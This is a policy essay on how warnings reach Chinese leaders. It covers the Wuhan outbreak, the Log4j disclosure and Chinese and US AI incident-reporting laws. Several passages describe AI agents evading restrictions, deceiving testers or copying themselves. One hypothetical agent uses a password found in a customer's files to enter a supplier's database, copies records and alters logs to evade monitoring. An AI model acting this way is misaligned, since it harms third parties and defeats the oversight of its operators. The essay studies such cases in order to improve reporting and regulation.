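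Experts have long reached China's leaders with advice on technology. Wang's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* recounts how four scientists wrote to the leadership on 3 March 1986 to urge investment in advanced technology. Deng Xiaoping wrote on the letter that the matter needed a swift decision. More than 200 experts spent the next six months drawing up the plan that became the 863 Program, a major source of state support for high technology. In 1984 a letter from 32 scientists led to China's first Antarctic station, which opened about a year later.

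These precedents show that a memorandum can lead the state to act quickly, but Wang selected cases that succeeded, and both letters were requests for leaders to build something. A scientist who warns about a dangerous model may be asking leaders to stop something they are proud of. That scientist's position is closer to the Ukraine expert's, particularly now that the Party wants AI to upgrade the whole economy.

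Concern about loss of control has nevertheless reached Chinese regulators. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a government-backed framework on AI risks, to which experts from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The CAC guided the work, and TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released the second version with CNCERT in September 2025. The framework calls for people to keep the final decision over AI systems and for "circuit breakers" to stop them in extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is domestic, which makes it better evidence of official thinking than a diplomatic statement.

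But the framework covers general kinds of failure, so a company can help write a warning about loss of control without admitting that its own model has evaded its restrictions. Political content has also been the main concern behind China's binding AI rules so far, so officials, like company engineers, would have reason to put political failures first. Sheehan and Singer describe this open process of drafting standards but do not discuss internal reports. These reports are state secrets, so outsiders cannot tell how often they deal with AI.

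## The Wuhan outbreak: an automatic warning system that officials bypassed

Internal bulletins and complaint reports reach Beijing only if an official chooses to send them. For disease outbreaks, China built a closed channel that was supposed to work without an official's decision. This channel is probably the closest precedent for automatic monitoring of AI systems. Leaked documents, an official inquiry and an international review have shown how it failed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

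### How the system was supposed to work

SARS, a lung disease caused by a new coronavirus, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. Local leaders were reluctant to share bad news, which delayed China's response. A former deputy director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) says in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* that the government then spent 730 million yuan on a reporting and early warning system.

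The warning system started in 2004. Hospitals entered patients' details into a computer, and health officers in Beijing could see them within hours of the diagnosis, according to a New York Times investigation carried by the NZ Herald. Because a new disease is not on any official list, doctors could report patients who did not respond to the usual treatment under the heading "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause).

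This design should have prevented the kind of filtering that Pan and Chen found in J. Prefecture, because city officials would have no draft to drop a case from. In the earlier worked example, bad news got through four levels only 24% of the time. A single doctor as willing to report as each of those officials would deliver it 70% of the time. If three hospitals see cases and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 97%.

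The system had worked in November 2019, when China CDC alerted the public to pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. Gao Fu, the agency's director, said that year that viruses like SARS could emerge at any time but that there would never be another SARS incident.

However, hospitals also answered to local Party bureaucracies, and over time they got used to asking local health officials before reporting a troublesome infection. If all three hospitals wait for the same health commission, the 97% chance of a report falls to the chance that the commission allows one. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better*, the political scientist Dali Yang (2026) compares the system to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

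### From the first patients to the first entry

Doctors in Wuhan noticed the disease quickly. On 24 December 2019, some sent a sample from a patient with puzzling pneumonia to a private laboratory. By 27 December, a company had pieced together most of the genome of a virus similar to SARS and alerted Wuhan officials, according to an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020).

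On the same day, Zhang Jixian, a head of respiratory medicine, told her hospital about three cases. The hospital informed the district disease control centre, and the city's centre began tests within hours. These details come from a report by the National Supervisory Commission, China's anti-corruption agency, which Xinhua (2020) published. The news travelled upward, but only through local offices. By 30 December those offices had counted 25 cases, but hospitals had apparently entered none of them in the national system.

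At 15:10 that day, the city health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice asking about such patients. Somebody posted it online 12 minutes later, and a second notice leaked that evening. Yang writes that Gao learned of the outbreak from social media. His agency sent experts, who reached Wuhan the next morning. On 31 December the city announced 27 cases and said it had found no clear spread between people.

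Accounts differ on how the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak. China maintains that it reported the outbreak immediately. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2023), the WHO heard on 31 December through an inquiry from Taiwan's health authorities, an alert on a disease-monitoring website, and its own Beijing office, which noticed Wuhan's bulletin. The inquiry and the alert began with a Chinese news report about one of the notices.

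Hospitals entered some of the first cases in the national system on 3 January. That day a district official told the doctor who handled infection reports at Wuhan Central Hospital to "report only after superiors had notified us". New city rules also limited the count to people who had visited a particular seafood market or been in close contact with a patient who had. China CDC registered no new cases from 5 to 17 January, while hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere.

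The market rule was especially damaging. Later studies cited by the Independent Panel linked only 55% to 66% of the early laboratory-confirmed cases to the market, so requiring a market visit would have missed a third or more of them, apart from those who qualified as contacts. The rule also made the market theory harder to disprove, because if officials count only patients with a link to the market, every case they count will appear to support it.

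### The reprimand of Li Wenliang

Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, helped spread the news outside official channels. At 17:43 on 30 December he told a chat group of former classmates that there were seven confirmed SARS cases from the market. An hour later he wrote that the virus was a coronavirus whose type was still unknown. He asked the group to warn their families without passing the message on, but screenshots spread.

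Hospital managers questioned Li the next morning, and on 3 January he spent an hour at a police station, where police gave him a written reprimand. He continued working, fell ill a week later and died of the virus on 7 February. State television had already reported on 2 January that eight doctors had been punished for "rumour-mongering", and that broadcast would have reached far more doctors than news of Li's reprimand. Yang told the Associated Press that it amounted to intimidating all of Wuhan's doctors.

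Li's death caused public outrage, and the National Supervisory Commission investigated. It concluded in March that the police had acted improperly. The police withdrew the reprimand, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers, Elmer reported. But the commission also noted that Li had not checked his information and that some of it was inaccurate. The disease was indeed not SARS, but people who wait until every detail is right can rarely give an early warning.

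The commission's report gives useful timings but does not explain why hospitals failed to use the national system, because the commission left the slow official response for other bodies to investigate. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) points to the harsher tone of the accompanying interview, which accused "hostile forces" of turning a loyal Party member into an anti-system hero.

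### The genome and the closed laboratory

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the virus's genome by 2 January. The National Health Commission, China's top health authority, secretly forbade laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and have four state laboratories confirm the result. The first reason justifies strict rules for handling samples, but not a ban on publishing the sequence, which cannot infect anyone. The second might justify a few days' delay.

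Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, finished his own sequence on 5 January. That day he told the commission that the virus was probably infectious and recommended precautions in public places. His team saw no obvious action and published the sequence without permission on 11 January. State laboratories released theirs the next day. Before these releases, Thai scientists had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

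The authorities also closed Zhang's laboratory, but sources disagree about when. Kang (2024), in *Chinese scientist who first published COVID sequence stages protest*, and another Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Toxic*, say that China's top health official ordered it shut on 6 January. South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close* says that Shanghai's health commission ordered it shut on 12 January for unspecified "rectification". Both dates could be right if there were two orders.

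If the order came on 12 January, it looks like a penalty for publishing. By 6 January, however, Zhang had published nothing and had only sent his superiors a confidential warning, so an order on that date would mean that even reporting confidentially through the proper channel was risky. No source proves the motive in either case. Zhang later lost a post at China CDC, and in 2024 he slept outside his laboratory after guards barred him from it.

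### What Beijing knew and what it published

| Date | What central authorities had learned | What officials told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Before 30 December | Apparently nothing | Nothing |
| 30–31 December | A cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | 27 cases; no clear spread between people |
| 2–5 January | A new coronavirus similar to SARS; Zhang's warning | Pneumonia of unknown cause |
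| 13 January | A case in Thailand | No new cases in Wuhan |
| 14–15 January | Spread between people "possible"; top internal alert declared | Low risk of sustained spread |
| 20 January | Experts' finding that the virus spread between people | The same finding, on national television |

Beijing does not seem to have known about the outbreak until 30 December. For the next two weeks, it badly underestimated how easily the virus spread, partly because information was filtered locally. According to Good Authority, a local team had found a family with several infected members by 30 December, but China CDC's experts did not see the team's report.

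The centre's experts also made mistakes. A second team, sent on 8 January, found no clear evidence of spread between people, although more than half a dozen medical workers fell ill during its stay. The team had looked for severe pneumonia in people who had been to the market. Yang argues that officials had plenty of data but interpreted it too narrowly, a problem that better reporting alone would not have fixed.

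From 14 January the leadership knew much more than it published. Internal documents described in Global News' *Coronavirus* (2020) show that the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that this was the "most severe challenge since SARS in 2003". He was relaying instructions from Xi Jinping and two other leaders, but the memo does not specify what those instructions were, so it is unclear exactly what Xi knew. The commission sent provinces 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed".

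The public warning came on 20 January. In the six days before it, Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and more than 3,000 people caught the virus, by later estimates. Better reporting to top officials could not have ended this silence, because they already had the information.

It is also unclear who was responsible for the missing cases between 5 and 17 January, and local and national officials had an obvious reason to blame each other. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials failed to report the cases or national officials failed to record them. In a later investigation, it reported that Wuhan bureaucrats had misled the central government. But Yuen Kwok-yung, a Hong Kong microbiologist, says that on 12 January he told every level of the CDC, including Beijing, about six infected members of a family in Shenzhen. National figures did not include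 them until 19 January. Wuhan's mayor said he could not disclose information without authorisation.

### Fast action in China and late action elsewhere

Some experts defend the six-day delay. Ray Yip, a former head of the American disease control agency's office in China, said that officials "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing". Officials distributed test kits, opened fever clinics and loosened the criteria for a case, and Wuhan's daily count of cases soon rose from 4 to 17 to 136. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, warned that premature alarms damage officials' credibility.

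On 23 January, with 830 reported cases, China locked down Wuhan. A joint WHO-China mission judged that the measures rapidly reduced transmission. The mission was not neutral, because a Chinese official had lobbied the visiting scientists for praise. But the Independent Panel also cited China's lockdown as evidence that strict measures could stop an outbreak. Michael Swaine, a specialist on China, writes that the leadership moved with "at times ruthless efficiency" once it recognised the danger.

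Many open societies had the information and still acted late. The WHO declared a global emergency on 30 January, but most governments did not take concerted action until March. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". The United States had the highest overall score on an international index of epidemic readiness and almost two months to prepare after China's public warning. Two other open societies, New Zealand and South Korea, contained the virus early, but so did authoritarian China and Vietnam, so the type of government did not reliably predict which countries acted well.

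The first weeks in Wuhan mattered even though action elsewhere also came late. The New York Times cites two studies: one found that acting a week earlier in January could have cut infections by two-thirds, and the other found that acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95% of China's cases. Both figures depend on the government taking drastic measures with much weaker evidence than it had when it acted.

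### Lessons for monitoring AI

China has since tried to fix the reporting system. A law revised in 2025 allows the strictest controls against a disease of unknown cause, bans interference with reporting and protects people who report. In February 2026 the authorities introduced rewards for the first people to report major outbreaks. Hospitals must now track how many patients visit fever clinics. Yang thinks China will probably handle the next outbreak better, but that officials may still find it risky to speak openly in the uncertain first days.

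An automatic monitor for AI could go further by copying a developer's logs straight to a regulator, without relying on engineers to report incidents as the Wuhan system relied on doctors to enter cases. But someone would still have to decide which of the millions of log entries count as incidents. Alibaba's researchers at first mistook their agent's misconduct for an ordinary security problem, and a company under pressure could classify every alert that way. A regulator could also repeat the mistake of the market rule by counting only failures that resemble a known one. Crude signals that need no diagnosis, such as the volume of unexplained network traffic, might serve the same purpose as the fever-clinic counts.

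Early warnings about AI will often be partly wrong, as Li's was. An engineer may report that a model is deceiving its testers when the real cause is a software bug. If the law protects only accurate reports, engineers will wait until they are certain.

An AI failure may be visible to fewer people than an outbreak, which weakens the comparison. Sick people go to hospital on their own initiative, and several Wuhan hospitals saw similar patients within days. A private company, a laboratory in Shanghai and scientists in Thailand independently detected the virus, so officials could delay the news by weeks but had little chance of hiding it permanently. A model in training may be visible only to the company that owns it, and it may behave differently when tested, so a failure could stay hidden much longer than the Wuhan outbreak did.

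## The Log4j case and China's rules on reporting software flaws and AI incidents

In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, software that companies all over the world rely on. He told the people who maintain it, and his employer told the Chinese government 19 days later. Unlike in the Wuhan outbreak, foreigners learned of the problem before Beijing did. China's industry ministry reportedly suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud over the delay. The case is relevant to AI because it shows how the state reacted when a company reported a technical fault to outsiders before telling the government.

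### The ministry hears late

Log4j is free software that keeps a record of what other programs do, and developers have built it into thousands of products. A feature added in 2013 let it fetch data from other computers while writing to the record. An attacker who got the right line of text into the record could run their own code on the machine. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

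The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, gives the fullest timeline in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). On 24 November, the engineer emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j, a description of the flaw and a demonstration of how to exploit it. Apache's volunteers wrote the repair on a public website, as open-source projects usually do. On 9 December, before they released it, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging app WeChat. The engineer alerted Apache, which released the repair the next day. Five days after the flaw became public, one internet company was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

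The ministry first learned of the flaw from a third party, whose report ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* dates to 9 December. Alibaba called the ministry on 13 December, after the flaw had become public. On 22 December, a Chinese business newspaper reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership set up to share information about security threats. According to Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021), the ministry would reassess the partnership after six months in light of the company's internal reforms. The South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* noted that the ministry had published no statement about its decision.

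Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was and had followed industry practice by telling Apache, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Says It Didn't Know Severity of Bug* (2021). This explanation is convenient, but it may well be true. The engineer had told the people who could repair the software, and nothing suggests that anyone at Alibaba was trying to hide bad news.

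It is also unclear whether Alibaba broke the law. New rules obliged companies to report flaws in their own products within two days, but Log4j belonged to Apache. If Alibaba's products contained Log4j, the deadline would have been 26 November, and the company would have missed it by 17 days. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked the Chinese government about the penalty. In July 2022 a Chinese diplomat read out a statement from the ministry. It described Alibaba's discovery and its report to the software's provider as "worthy of recognition" but did not mention a penalty. The diplomat would not answer further questions.

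A company that wants to stay out of trouble will probably decide to tell the ministry about everything early, which would improve upward reporting. But the American board worried that engineers would also become less willing to tell foreign maintainers, who need the information most.

### What the 2021 rules require

The industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry issued the rules on software flaws in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September, less than three months before the engineer's email. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry's online platform within two days. It must also repair the flaw and tell users if they need to take action. A company that refuses to comply, or causes serious harm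 by breaking the rules, can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the manager responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. The rules encourage but do not require people to report flaws in other companies' products.

The rules on publication are stricter. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has dealt with it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess this jointly with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which then control publication. During "major national events", they may publish only with the police ministry's approval. They may not send unpublished details abroad to anyone except the maker. That exception seems to cover the engineer's email to Apache.

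Careful researchers everywhere do much of this too. They normally keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready because publishing early helps attackers, as the rush to exploit Log4j showed. The Chinese rules differ mainly in giving the government early knowledge of flaws and making secrecy a legal duty.

The rules also forbid researchers to deliberately exaggerate a flaw's risks. That may be reasonable for ordinary software, where a working demonstration can show what an attacker could do. It would work badly for AI, because a researcher who warns that a model might one day evade its operators can rarely prove it, and a company that dislikes the warning could call it exaggeration. It is doubtful, though, that the rules would apply to such a warning, since a model's tendency to deceive its testers is probably not a security flaw in the way that a hole in the software running it is.

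### Where the reports go

According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the industry ministry must pass the reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. CNCERT runs its own database of flaws and shares it with partner organisations, which are supposed to use it to protect their customers. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Another partner is Topsec, a security company that Cary and Del Rosso describe as a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

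An intelligence service that learns of a flaw before a fix is ready can use it to break into foreign systems. Early access does not prove that a service has done so, and most of the evidence is circumstantial. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analysed a different database, run by the Ministry of State Security itself, and concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could exploit them. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

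Since 2018, participants in Chinese hacking contests have had to report the flaws they find to the government. A Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chats in which employees of the Chinese security company i-Soon discussed a request to the police ministry for unpublished flaws found at one such contest. The United States later charged several of the company's employees with hacking for Chinese intelligence agencies, which China denies.

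The Cyber Safety Review Board examined classified and public information on the Log4j case and found no confirmed attack by China or anyone else before 9 December. It found only some activity that looked like tests of the engineer's demonstration. The ministry did not yet know about the flaw, so this finding is unsurprising and is weak evidence of what happens when companies report on time.

The public seems to have lost information since the rules took effect. CNCERT's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. In 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry received reports of flaws but did not pass them to the manufacturers, so CNCERT was waiting for repairs that never came. One foreign manufacturer told them it was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry but receiving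 no reports from it, while reports from Chinese researchers had fallen sharply. This is one company's experience, and other causes could have contributed to a single year's decline.

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson told Bloomberg that the rules aim to prevent leaks and unauthorised disclosure, and that they explicitly support giving information directly to a product's maker, including a foreign one. The text of the rules confirms the point about makers. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the system could strengthen China's defences, because security companies that can see every report can block an attack before a fix exists. The two researchers could not confirm that companies have this access.

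American agencies hoard flaws too. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools allegedly stolen from the National Security Agency. But Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs an international hacking contest, told Bloomberg that the agency does not force his organisation to disclose flaws to it.

A government's motive for secrecy will depend on the kind of AI failure. If a company discovers a trick that makes a rival's model reveal customers' data, an intelligence service might want to keep the trick secret so it can use it. News that a model disobeys its own developer can't be used this way, so officials would have less reason to withhold it, other than to avoid embarrassment.

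### Hours to report, but mainly after harm

An AI failure in China would more likely come under the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. In DLA Piper's (2025) summary, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and that has negative effects on the nation, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human action or a software defect, so an AI agent wrecking a database could qualify.

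The deadlines are very short. The CAC explained them in an official interview that a Chinese news site carried, Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025).

| Who has the incident | Who must hear first | Deadline | Further time for major cases to reach the CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | Sector regulator and police | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Central Party or government body | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
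| Any other network operator | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | 1 hour |

If everyone follows the rules, the CAC will hear of a major incident within five hours. This leaves little time for the kind of bargaining that slowed the first reports from Wuhan. But the official who first receives a report still has to judge whether the incident is major. The measures limit this discretion by setting numerical thresholds for four levels of severity. These thresholds work better for counting leaked records than for assessing a model's intentions.

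On paper, the incentives favour reporting. An operator that reports late, leaves things out, lies or conceals an incident faces heavier penalties if great harm results. One that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly may receive a lighter penalty or none. However, companies could already be penalised for failing to report. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the duty to report comes from earlier laws and that the measures create no new substantive obligations.

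The CAC also opened a hotline, 12387, a website, an email address and other ways to report incidents. Individuals and other organisations can use them as well as the company concerned, so an official in Beijing might hear about an incident that both the company and the province had kept quiet. In 2026 the CAC added a public channel for complaints about AI. Like the screenshots that exposed Chinese chatbots, these complaints will mostly concern faults that users can see.

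Since 2023, companies that offer AI services to the public have also had to remove illegal content, retrain or adjust the model if necessary, and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes this as a system for controlling information that has no direct connection to catastrophic risks. A company would have to report a chatbot's illegal political statement, but not necessarily a chatbot's attempt to copy itself to another server.

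### The emergency guide and its gap

China's closest equivalent to an incident system designed for AI is a guide that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released on 22 September 2025. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, the guide divides incidents into harmful content, data problems such as leaks or tampering, and cyberattacks such as altering a model or knocking it offline. It grades them at four levels by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. The top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the next includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data.

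Companies that follow the guide set up a response team, hold drills and monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. They contain incidents, for instance by suspending the service, and notify regulators of significant ones. Some already have such arrangements. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had held at least one full emergency drill in the past year and had 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks. It also said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. When the institute compared companies in 2025, it found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though OpenAI described internal plans for responding to them.

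The guide does not mention loss of control, although the second version of the committee's separate framework on AI risks discussed it that same month. An incident involving a disobedient agent would fit poorly into any of the three categories. If the agent copied customer records, a company would probably report a data leak. The report would be accurate, but regulators might never learn that the agent had leaked the data on its own initiative.

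The guide is also a recommended practice, not a law. In October 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to include AI for the first time, but the new article only commits the state to support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no binding obligations for developers.

### Three American state laws

American law on AI incidents comes mainly from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newer laws.

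| Law | In force from | Incident reports | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | Published safety frameworks; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | A similar duty | Annual independent audits from 2028, the first in any state |

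These deadlines are much longer than China's. California allows 15 days, which is 90 times the four hours that an ordinary Chinese company has. Faster reporting is not always better, because a company may need days to work out whether the fault lay in its model or in a misconfigured server, and a report made within an hour of an incident will often be wrong.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention, tests them on ten cases, and compares existing laws with the results. Under SB 53, most incidents count only once harm has occurred. If thieves copy a frontier model, the company need not report it until the theft harms someone. The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt,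 or more than $1 billion in property damage.

One important exception is that a company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues consider this the only trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm, and it covers the kind of failure that the Chinese guide leaves out. They want more such triggers and cite the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Their own criteria also have limits, since applying them to a case of deliberate misalignment by an autonomous agent led to a recommendation to share information rather than escalate.

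Reports under these laws can also be kept from the public. California's go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law, and the office publishes only an anonymised yearly summary. But the state requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can at least compare a company's promises with any information that leaks.

Whistleblower protection therefore matters more. If an employee who works on serious risks tells the authorities about a catastrophic danger, SB 53 forbids the company to punish them. The law does not cover all employees, and one who wins a lawsuit may still struggle to find another job in a small industry. The CAC interview carried by Huanqiu mentions leniency for companies that report promptly but no protection for employees who report their own company. A Chinese engineer can call the hotline but may reasonably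 worry about who will find out.

### One failure under both sets of rules

Suppose a company's AI agent is tidying a customer's files. It finds a password in them, uses it to enter a supplier's database and copies 10,000 customer records to speed up its work. Nobody told it to do this, and it causes no injuries. An engineer notices the next morning.

If the company is in Hangzhou and the copying counts as harm to data with wider effects, it must tell the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. If the database belongs to a power grid, the company must tell the sector regulator and the police within one hour. If the agent also exploited an unknown flaw in the supplier's software, the 2021 rules encourage the company to tell the software's maker and the industry ministry. After the Log4j case, it would be unwise to leave out the ministry. Officials would therefore know about the break-in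 within hours, although the report might describe it as a leaked password.

A company in San Francisco might not have to report the same event under SB 53, because the damage is far below a billion dollars and the agent has not deceived its developer. Gomez and colleagues use a breach affecting 10,000 users as an example of moderate harm that the law misses. Older data-breach laws might still require the company to notify the people affected. If the agent had altered its logs to evade the company's monitoring, and the deception pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe, the company would have 15 days to report it to the state.

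On paper, the Chinese government would be more likely than California's to hear about this failure, and would hear much sooner. The public would be more likely to hear about it in California, where the supplier could publish what it had found, as Hugging Face did, and reporters could ask the company whether an agent was responsible. A supplier in Hangzhou could call the hotline or the police, but a newspaper that wanted to run the story would have to consider how the propaganda department might react, especially if the company was a national champion. Foreign developers with similar agents would probably learn nothing unless the company chose to publish, as Alibaba's researchers did with ROME.

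If the supplier's defences had stopped the agent before it copied anything, the Chinese measures and most of California's triggers would probably not have applied, because there would have been no harm. The engineers would still have learned just as much about the agent. In aviation, by contrast, international rules require investigators to examine near misses as well as crashes, without assigning blame.

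## Censored data and the AI systems meant to inform rulers

Petitions, internal bulletins and incident reports all depend on people who may suffer for telling the truth. A ruler could try to bypass them by having an AI system analyse what citizens write, buy and do. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) quotes Yuval Noah Harari's 2018 prediction that machine learning could turn the old handicap of dictatorships, their wish to gather all information and power in one place, into a "decisive advantage".

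The political scientist Eddie Yang argued in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* (2023) that the more a regime represses, the worse its AI should become at helping it repress. People who fear punishment hide their views, so an AI system trained on their posts has less information about dissent to learn from.

### Eddie Yang's experiment

Yang began with 10 million Weibo posts from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Cory Doctorow's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (Pluralistic, 2023). Companies did not yet have to censor certain posts about the pandemic, so Yang treated the 10 million posts as a fair record of what people thought. He had also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. He used its scores as a reference for which posts a censor would now remove.

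He then simulated repression by changing the training data as if some users who would have written a sensitive post had kept quiet and others had written something they did not believe. More of these changes represented a more repressive regime. As repression rose, an AI system trained on the data became less accurate at identifying the posts that a censor would want to remove.

It fell further in a simulated crisis, when users stopped hiding their views. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people dislike a policy. In ordinary times, 900 keep quiet and 100 post hints, and a system trained on the hints catches 80 of them. In a crisis, when the ruler most needs the system, all 1,000 people post, and the 900 newcomers use blunt language that was rare in its training data. If the system still catches 80 of the original 100 but only 30% of the newcomers' posts, its overall success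 rate drops from 80% to 35%.

Adding more posts from the same source barely helped, since cautious people leave out the same things however much they write. Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, helped more. Even then, the system was far less accurate than one trained on a full set of candid posts.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Its starting data were probably less candid than the design required, because the publicised punishment of eight doctors had already given people a reason to be careful. The answer key came from a company that works under censorship, so any dissent its model missed counted as harmless. Another of Farrell's readers doubted that people reveal their true opinions in a crisis.

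Yang measured how accurately AI censors. Pluralistic presents his result as showing that AI also gets worse at uncovering the public mood. That inference is reasonable, since a system that can't recognise dissent would be poor at measuring public opinion, but it goes beyond what Yang measured.

### How a system can return a regime's own assumptions

Yang's experiment ends when the system gives its answer. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) were more worried about what happens after officials act on that answer. A machine learning system makes predictions, compares them with results and adjusts. If its earlier predictions helped produce those results, it can keep confirming a mistake. Their example is a system that learns from arrest records to identify possible dissidents. Police watch the people it picks out and arrest more of them, and the new arrests go back into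 the data as evidence that it was right.

Evidence of such a loop comes from the United States. Pluralistic describes how Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave a commercial policing program Oakland's drug arrests from 2010 and had it predict where people would use drugs in 2011. The program pointed to a mostly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although survey data showed drug use all over the city. When the researchers simulated police following the program's predictions and recording what they found, it pointed to the same neighbourhood even more strongly.

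Lum and Isaac could expose the error because they had a survey that did not depend on the police. Farrell and colleagues think authoritarian governments would often have no comparable independent data. The leader's ideology would influence which goals the system pursued, what data it received and how officials interpreted the results, so the results would tend to confirm what the leader already believed. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased system can at least protest with some chance of success.

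Their best Chinese example is Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he described as a victory for big data and AI. Some officials had met their targets by moving villagers into city apartments, where the villagers fell back into poverty. The case supports the claim that bad data can mislead a leader, but the "spiral" was neither complete nor permanent, because Xi found out and went on to question the use of uniform numerical targets.

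Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and welcomed Yang's paper as proper evidence for a similar view. The paper is evidence that repression spoils the data, but it does not test the loop, which could occur even if no official were afraid.

### Behaviour that is hard to fake

One reply is that governments no longer have to rely on what people write. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that transport networks, payment systems and "smart city" projects all supply data to Chinese surveillance. A commuter can praise the government online without meaning it, but a year of train journeys is much harder to fake, and a face is harder still. Chinese companies dominated an American government ranking of facial-recognition systems, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022).

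Such systems do seem to have helped the authorities. In *AI-tocracy*, the economist David Yang and his colleagues combined data on Chinese facial-recognition companies with records of government contracts. They found that local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The contracts also benefited the companies. ScienceBlog quotes the researchers' conclusion that investment in political control "stimulates further frontier innovation".

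This is good evidence that repression doesn't make AI useless to a dictator, but weaker evidence that AI keeps a dictator informed. A camera can help police find the organisers of a protest without showing what the protest was about. If people then stay at home, officials lose one of the few signals of discontent that nobody had to report.

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, a 2021 paper, argues that China censors selectively, so that the internet still informs the central government but doesn't help people organise against it. That fits what King and colleagues found in 2011. Farrell, Newman and Wallace doubt that this approach will last, because Beijing has put more emphasis on social harmony and on protecting senior officials.

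### Whether newer models escape the problem

Yang was presenting his results by April 2023, so they predate the current generation of language models. These models learn from text written all over the world, which resembles the Twitter data that helped in his experiment. They may also need fewer local examples. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that language models could learn to identify political dissent from only a few samples.

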